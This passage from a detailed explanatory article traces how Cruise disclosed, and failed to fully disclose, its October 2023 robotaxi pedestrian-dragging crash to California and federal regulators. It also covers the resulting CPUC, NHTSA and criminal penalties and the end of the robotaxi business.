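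Messages that predate the CPUC's complaint give Alvarado's account some support. On 10 October Raman wrote in a shared document that "we offered but did not screen share", and on the morning of 24 October Alvarado told her the same thing. But Raman was not on the call and probably learned this from Alvarado, so the messages are better evidence that his story was consistent than that it was true. Bezawit Dilgassa, the CPUC analyst who formally requested the video on 5 October, states in *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (2023) that Cruise never volunteered footage to her either, but she had no part in the disputed call. Neither account of the offer is clearly better. Kong's claim about the "immediate" stop is more serious, and Quinn Emanuel reports no response to it from Alvarado.

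Cruise supplied the video on 19 October, the last day allowed. Its written summary said that the car had pulled out of its lane to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), but again did not mention that the woman was underneath the car.

### From the DMV's request to the suspension

On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for a "full video" by midnight. It was to include all nine camera views and run from 60 seconds before the collision to the point where police told the remote operator to disable the car. Cruise's lawyers and government affairs staff debated whether to hand anything over, and the company offered to share its screen instead. One employee said that Cruise "did not commit to anything" at a meeting on other business the next day. The DMV sent a link for uploading the file, and Cruise replied that it wanted to show the video before uploading it.

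On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute video in two parts, from six cameras. It covered roughly the period the DMV had asked for but left out some views, including those from the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the pullover maneuver most clearly. Staff had cited technical reasons for the missing views. The woman's legs were visible from only one side angle. A DMV official felt that Cruise had skipped part of the footage, and Cruise attendees found the mood "very mistrustful". The DMV insisted on the nine-camera recording, and Cruise uploaded the Full Video at 12:19 p.m. that day.

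Three days later, at another meeting on other business, a DMV representative said that Cruise had "misled" them, and a highway patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about. Raman insisted that Cruise had shown the Full Video on 3 October. Wood then explained the second movement aloud to the DMV, apparently for the first time.

Raman and Alvarado spent that evening calling their contacts. Alvarado reported that a DMV official believed him about the video but said the department had missed the second movement because Cruise had not gone over the end of it. Raman reported that a highway patrol official had felt "punked" but later apologized, and she thought they had "rehabilitated the dynamic". Alvarado's report comes only from Cruise. If it is accurate, at least one DMV official had privately accepted Cruise's version, though the department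 did not adopt that version.

On 23 October a political consultant warned Raman that the DMV was considering revoking Cruise's permission to operate. Estrada and then Vogt appealed to Gordon, who told Vogt that the officials at the 3 October meeting did not remember seeing the Full Video. According to Estrada, Vogt conceded that Cruise should have drawn attention to the second movement. The DMV issued its suspension at 10:28 a.m. on 24 October.

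The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds for suspending two permits. For the deployment permit, the department found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the driverless testing permit, it cited an act or omission that made testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and a need for immediate suspension to protect people on the road. Cruise could still test with a human safety driver. To recover its permits, it had to explain, among other things, why it had not initially shared complete and unedited data.

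Two of these grounds concerned how the car behaved, so they would have stood even if Cruise had proved that the Full Video played. The other two depended on Cruise having "failed to disclose" the pullover maneuver. Cruise could have argued that playing the video was disclosure. Estrada wanted to fight on that point and told Bleich, "We have proof". Bleich thought the fight would be "difficult" to win because the DMV and the highway patrol had credibility, and he proposed hiring an outside firm to investigate.

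Cruise publicly repeated Estrada's position. According to Vice's *Cruise Self-Driving License Revoked After It Withheld Pedestrian Injury Footage, DMV Says*, a spokesperson said the company had shown the DMV the full video on 3 October and "played it multiple times". The spokesperson did not mention the connection trouble. At 10:49 a.m. Vogt published a blog post in which he acknowledged that the car had pulled the woman forward about 20 feet. He also wrote that shortly after the crash Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video".

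That was untrue of the CPUC, which received the video 17 days after the crash, and only because it had asked. At 9:51 a.m., less than an hour before the post appeared, Raman had asked Alvarado, a colleague at Cruise, whether the company had proactively shared the video with the CPUC. He had replied, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer." The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) includes the post in its case for sanctions.

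## The written crash reports, the penalties and the findings on intent

In a meeting, Cruise could let the video "speak for itself", but its crash reports to NHTSA had to describe the crash in words. The first two reports did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

### Three reports to NHTSA

A paralegal wrote the first report. At 11:30 a.m. on 3 October, as the DMV briefing was starting, he sent a draft to his supervisor, Rubenstein, and to Fenrick and Erik Moser, a communications director. Company policy required Fenrick and Moser to approve it. The Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the CPUC lists the edits that followed. The final version specified that the woman had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane, and it described the Nissan as "deflecting" her instead of "launching" her. The edits also removed a line about the lack of damage to the Cruise car.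 Nobody discussed whether to include the dragging. The paralegal said he didn't know about it, and he filed the 1-Day Report at 2:37 p.m., 57 minutes after Cruise had sent NHTSA the Full Video.

The lawyers who received the draft knew that regulators had missed the second movement. Rubenstein knew that NHTSA had missed it that morning, and Fenrick already had the draft when she messaged Raman about her "bigger concern" that no regulator had noticed it. Adding a sentence about the movement to the report would have addressed her concern.

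Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that the form called for a description of only the collision, not of what the car did afterward. The colleague who had set up Cruise's NHTSA reporting, and who was on vacation at the time of the crash, disagreed, as did the law firm. The form asks for "post-crash details", and Cruise's narrative already went beyond the collision by including the woman's walk across the car's lane.

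Those employees may still have been sincere. According to NHTSA's 2024 consent order, Cruise later reviewed its older crash reports and found four more that needed fuller descriptions of what its software had done. None of those crashes caused a severe injury. Cruise therefore seems to have written thin narratives out of habit, rather than devising the practice for this crash. That habit is a poor excuse here, because Cruise's own lawyers had already recognized how important the missing fact was.

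Rubenstein offered another justification in late October, after an employee submitted a question for a company-wide meeting. The employee asked why the report left out the movement and suggested that it "must have been an intentional decision, not an accidental oversight". Rubenstein drafted a reply for Fenrick to review, saying that the report's purpose was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video. Fenrick answered "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). But Rubenstein had known since 3 October that NHTSA had not seen the end of the video in its meeting with Cruise. Bleich did not use the reply at the company-wide meeting on 30 October, and instead asked staff to wait for the law firm's findings.

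The paralegal had even less supervision for the 10-Day Report, because he needed approval only if he decided there was something new to tell NHTSA. He asked three colleagues on Slack whether there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One of them, who dealt with the police, replied "Unfortunately no". He meant he had no news of the woman's condition, but the paralegal took this to mean there were no updates at all. The paralegal checked the incident database, reported "no updates related to this incident since the original submission", and repeated the first narrative. Days earlier, Forbes had published its story about the dragging.

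Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that any lawyer read the 10-Day Report before Cruise filed it. The firm dates the filing to 10 October, but the consent order dates it to 11 October. The order is probably more reliable, because NHTSA received the report and Cruise agreed to the order's text.

General Motors, Cruise's parent company, prompted the correction. Bleich had not read either report before he spoke with General Motors. He then asked for a copy of the first one and asked whether any later report mentioned the car's second movement. An employee told him that the next update was due on 15 November and that the team had not discussed adding the movement. Bleich wanted the update to be filed early and to be "complete and accurate". Rubenstein thought the addition was unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the dragging in a recall notice. After more pressure from General Motors,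 Bleich had it added. On 3 November Cruise told NHTSA in the 30-Day Report that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

By then NHTSA already had this information. It had watched the video, and it had opened a defect investigation on 16 October. The recall notice for 950 vehicles, which it received on 2 November, contained almost the same sentence.

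Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included Cruise's parent company, General Motors, quotes Cruise's internal debates at length but gives no names, quotations or citations for General Motors' interventions. It is therefore unclear when General Motors learned of the dragging and whether it could have pressed for a correction sooner.

### The CPUC settlement

On 1 December 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions. The commission accused Cruise of withholding a full account of the crash for 15 days, from Alvarado's phone call on 3 October to the day before Cruise supplied the video, and of misleading the public in its blog post of 24 October.

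The CPUC based its case mainly on its Rule 1.1, which forbids anyone doing business with it to mislead it "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law". The CPUC interprets the rule to mean that a company can break it by omitting an essential fact, whether or not it meant to mislead. Alvarado and Kong agreed that he had not mentioned the dragging, so the CPUC had a case whichever of them was right about the video.

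The CPUC's second basis was weaker. Cruise's permit required it to send the CPUC every report required under the DMV's rules, and the CPUC reasoned that Cruise had broken this condition because the DMV had found a failure to disclose. But the DMV regulation the order quotes is about unreasonable risk during testing and does not mention reports.

On 5 January 2024, Cruise offered to settle by paying $75,000 and providing extra safety data. Its *Motion for Alternative Dispute Resolution* proposed a "collaborative dialogue" with commission staff in place of the hearing. A week later, in a ruling for the California Public Utilities Commission (2024), administrative law judge Robert Mason denied the motion. Cruise was the only party to the case, he wrote, and would be negotiating "against and with itself". He asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, which is $7,500 for each of the 15 days instead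 of $5,000. Cruise later raised its offer to that amount.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024), whose officials had seen the Full Video on 3 October, opposed the settlement. It argued that the reports by Quinn Emanuel and Exponent were neither accurate nor complete, and that the CPUC should gather more evidence itself or hold the hearing it had planned. It also wanted the settlement to acknowledge what had happened and to set standards for handing over complete video and audio after a crash. Smith similarly complained that Cruise had blacked out many passages of the Exponent report, even the number of exterior camera views.

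These were reasonable requests. According to the agency, Mason thought a hearing would cause little cost or delay, and it would have allowed him to question Kong and Alvarado under oath about their conflicting accounts. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the CPUC nevertheless accepted the settlement in June 2024 without the further investigation the city wanted. Cruise agreed to pay the $112,500 and to send its collision reports to the CPUC and NHTSA at the same time. The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* adds that Cruise had to report monthly on every car that obstructed traffic after entering a minimal risk condition.

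The CPUC described the fine as the maximum allowed, according to Claims Journal (2024). It was the maximum under the provision behind the $7,500 figure, which lets the commission fine a passenger carrier instead of suspending its permit. The December order had also cited a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offense, but that law applies only where no other penalty exists.

### The NHTSA consent order

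NHTSA based its case on Cruise's first two written reports. In the consent order of 26 September 2024, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed them and "omitted that material information". The agency acknowledged that it had received the complete video before the 1-Day Report, but the video did not excuse the omission, because NHTSA's crash-reporting order required a written description. Cruise agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million under federal vehicle safety law. It did not admit in the order that NHTSA's assertion was correct.

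The penalty was probably near the limit for these two reports, though it looks small for a company of Cruise's size. If each report counted as one violation per day until the correction on 3 November, the maximum at 2023 rates would have been about $1.4 million. In return, Cruise obtained a release from civil penalties over all the crash reports it had filed under the same rules up to the date of the order.

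The order also put Cruise under closer supervision. Within 60 days the company had to submit a plan for reporting crashes properly and describing the software's role more objectively. Every 90 days it had to report its vehicles' mileage by zip code, its significant software updates, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. It also had to meet NHTSA quarterly, with General Motors present. The order did not close the separate investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

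### The criminal charge and the law firm's finding

On 14 November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing NHTSA with a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. They agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met certain terms for three years. Under this deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for the offense and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It also had to cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report on it annually.

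The false record was the 1-Day Report, which left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, said this omission made the report "inaccurate and incomplete" and that Cruise failed to correct it in the later report ten days after the crash. Prosecutors accepted that staff had tried to show NHTSA the dragging and had sent the agency the recording the same day, and they did not accuse Cruise of hiding the video.

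Quinn Emanuel had concluded in January that the evidence "does not establish that Cruise employees sought to intentionally mislead" regulators about the crash. When Cruise announced the findings, it described this conclusion more narrowly, as being about "its oral briefings on October 3". On that reading, the finding is compatible with the charge, which is about what Cruise wrote rather than what it said in meetings.

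The firm's wording is broader, but its reasons mostly concern the meetings. It cited the attempts to play the Full Video, the same-day upload to NHTSA, Alvarado's reported offer to the CPUC and the successful showing to city officials. Only the upload bears directly on the 1-Day Report. It helps Cruise, because a company trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would be unlikely to send the agency footage of it an hour before filing.

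Showing the video to city officials is weaker evidence of Cruise's good faith than the law firm suggested. The employees who persuaded Estrada to share the Full Video with the city had not watched it and didn't know it showed the dragging, so their openness is little evidence of what colleagues who did know were willing to disclose. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency objected to the law firm's use of Cruise's dealings with city officials as evidence of good faith.

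Quinn Emanuel also had evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. It reasoned that this did not establish an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is fair about the DMV meeting, because being relieved afterward doesn't prove that they had planned to deceive the DMV. But Cruise filed the 1-Day Report more than two hours after the meeting ended. By then at least one lawyer reviewing the report knew that regulators had missed the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel did not weigh this when it discussed intent. It attributed the omission to lawyers who had misunderstood the reporting rules and left too much to a paralegal.

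The criminal case also has gaps. A company can intend something only through its people, and the prosecutors' announcement does not identify the employees whose intent they meant. The paralegal is unlikely to be one of them if he did not know about the dragging. None of the messages that Quinn Emanuel quotes show a lawyer deciding to leave it out of the report. Cruise also had good reasons to accept a modest fine rather than go to trial, so its admission is weaker evidence than a verdict in a contested case would be. The charge also covers intent to "influence" an investigation, which requires less than an intent to conceal the dragging permanently.

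Still, the admission is probably the better evidence of Cruise's intent in the 1-Day Report. Prosecutors had interviewed witnesses and seen some of Cruise's privileged documents, and Cruise had much to lose by conceding intent, with investors already suing. *GM, Cruise Say DPA Has No Bearing On Securities Fraud Suit* (Chiem, 2024) reports that within two weeks General Motors and Cruise told a federal judge in Michigan that the agreement had no bearing on a proposed securities fraud class action.

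Press coverage has often failed to distinguish the video from the written report. Luu read five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report and suspected that four of the writers had not read it. He also found most of the online comments "way off base". The Drive later wrote that Cruise gave up the full video only on 19 October, but NHTSA had received it the day after the crash and the DMV on 13 October. Such mistakes make it look as if Cruise hid the footage from everyone, and they draw attention away from the omission it eventually admitted.

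### Departures and the end of the robotaxi business

Most of the people who handled the disclosures had left Cruise long before the company was penalized. Vogt resigned in November 2023. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among employees directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators, and much of the senior leadership left in mid-December. The firm blamed the disclosure failures on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It recommended that a small dedicated team reporting to the chief executive check that what Cruise told officials was accurate and complete. Prosecutors later cited the removal of the employees responsible, Cruise's cooperation and its decision to publish the law firm's findings as reasons for leniency.

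The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist.

Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reported that by the time of the criminal settlement, Cruise had resumed human-supervised driving in Phoenix and Dallas. Less than a month later, in December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. Both agreements were designed for a company that would keep running cars and have to show regulators that it had changed. The consent order also binds Cruise's parents and successors, so the closure did not cancel it. Its two-year base term ended on 26 September 2026, although NHTSA had the option to extend it by up to a year. Under its original terms, the deferred prosecution agreement lasts until November 2027.
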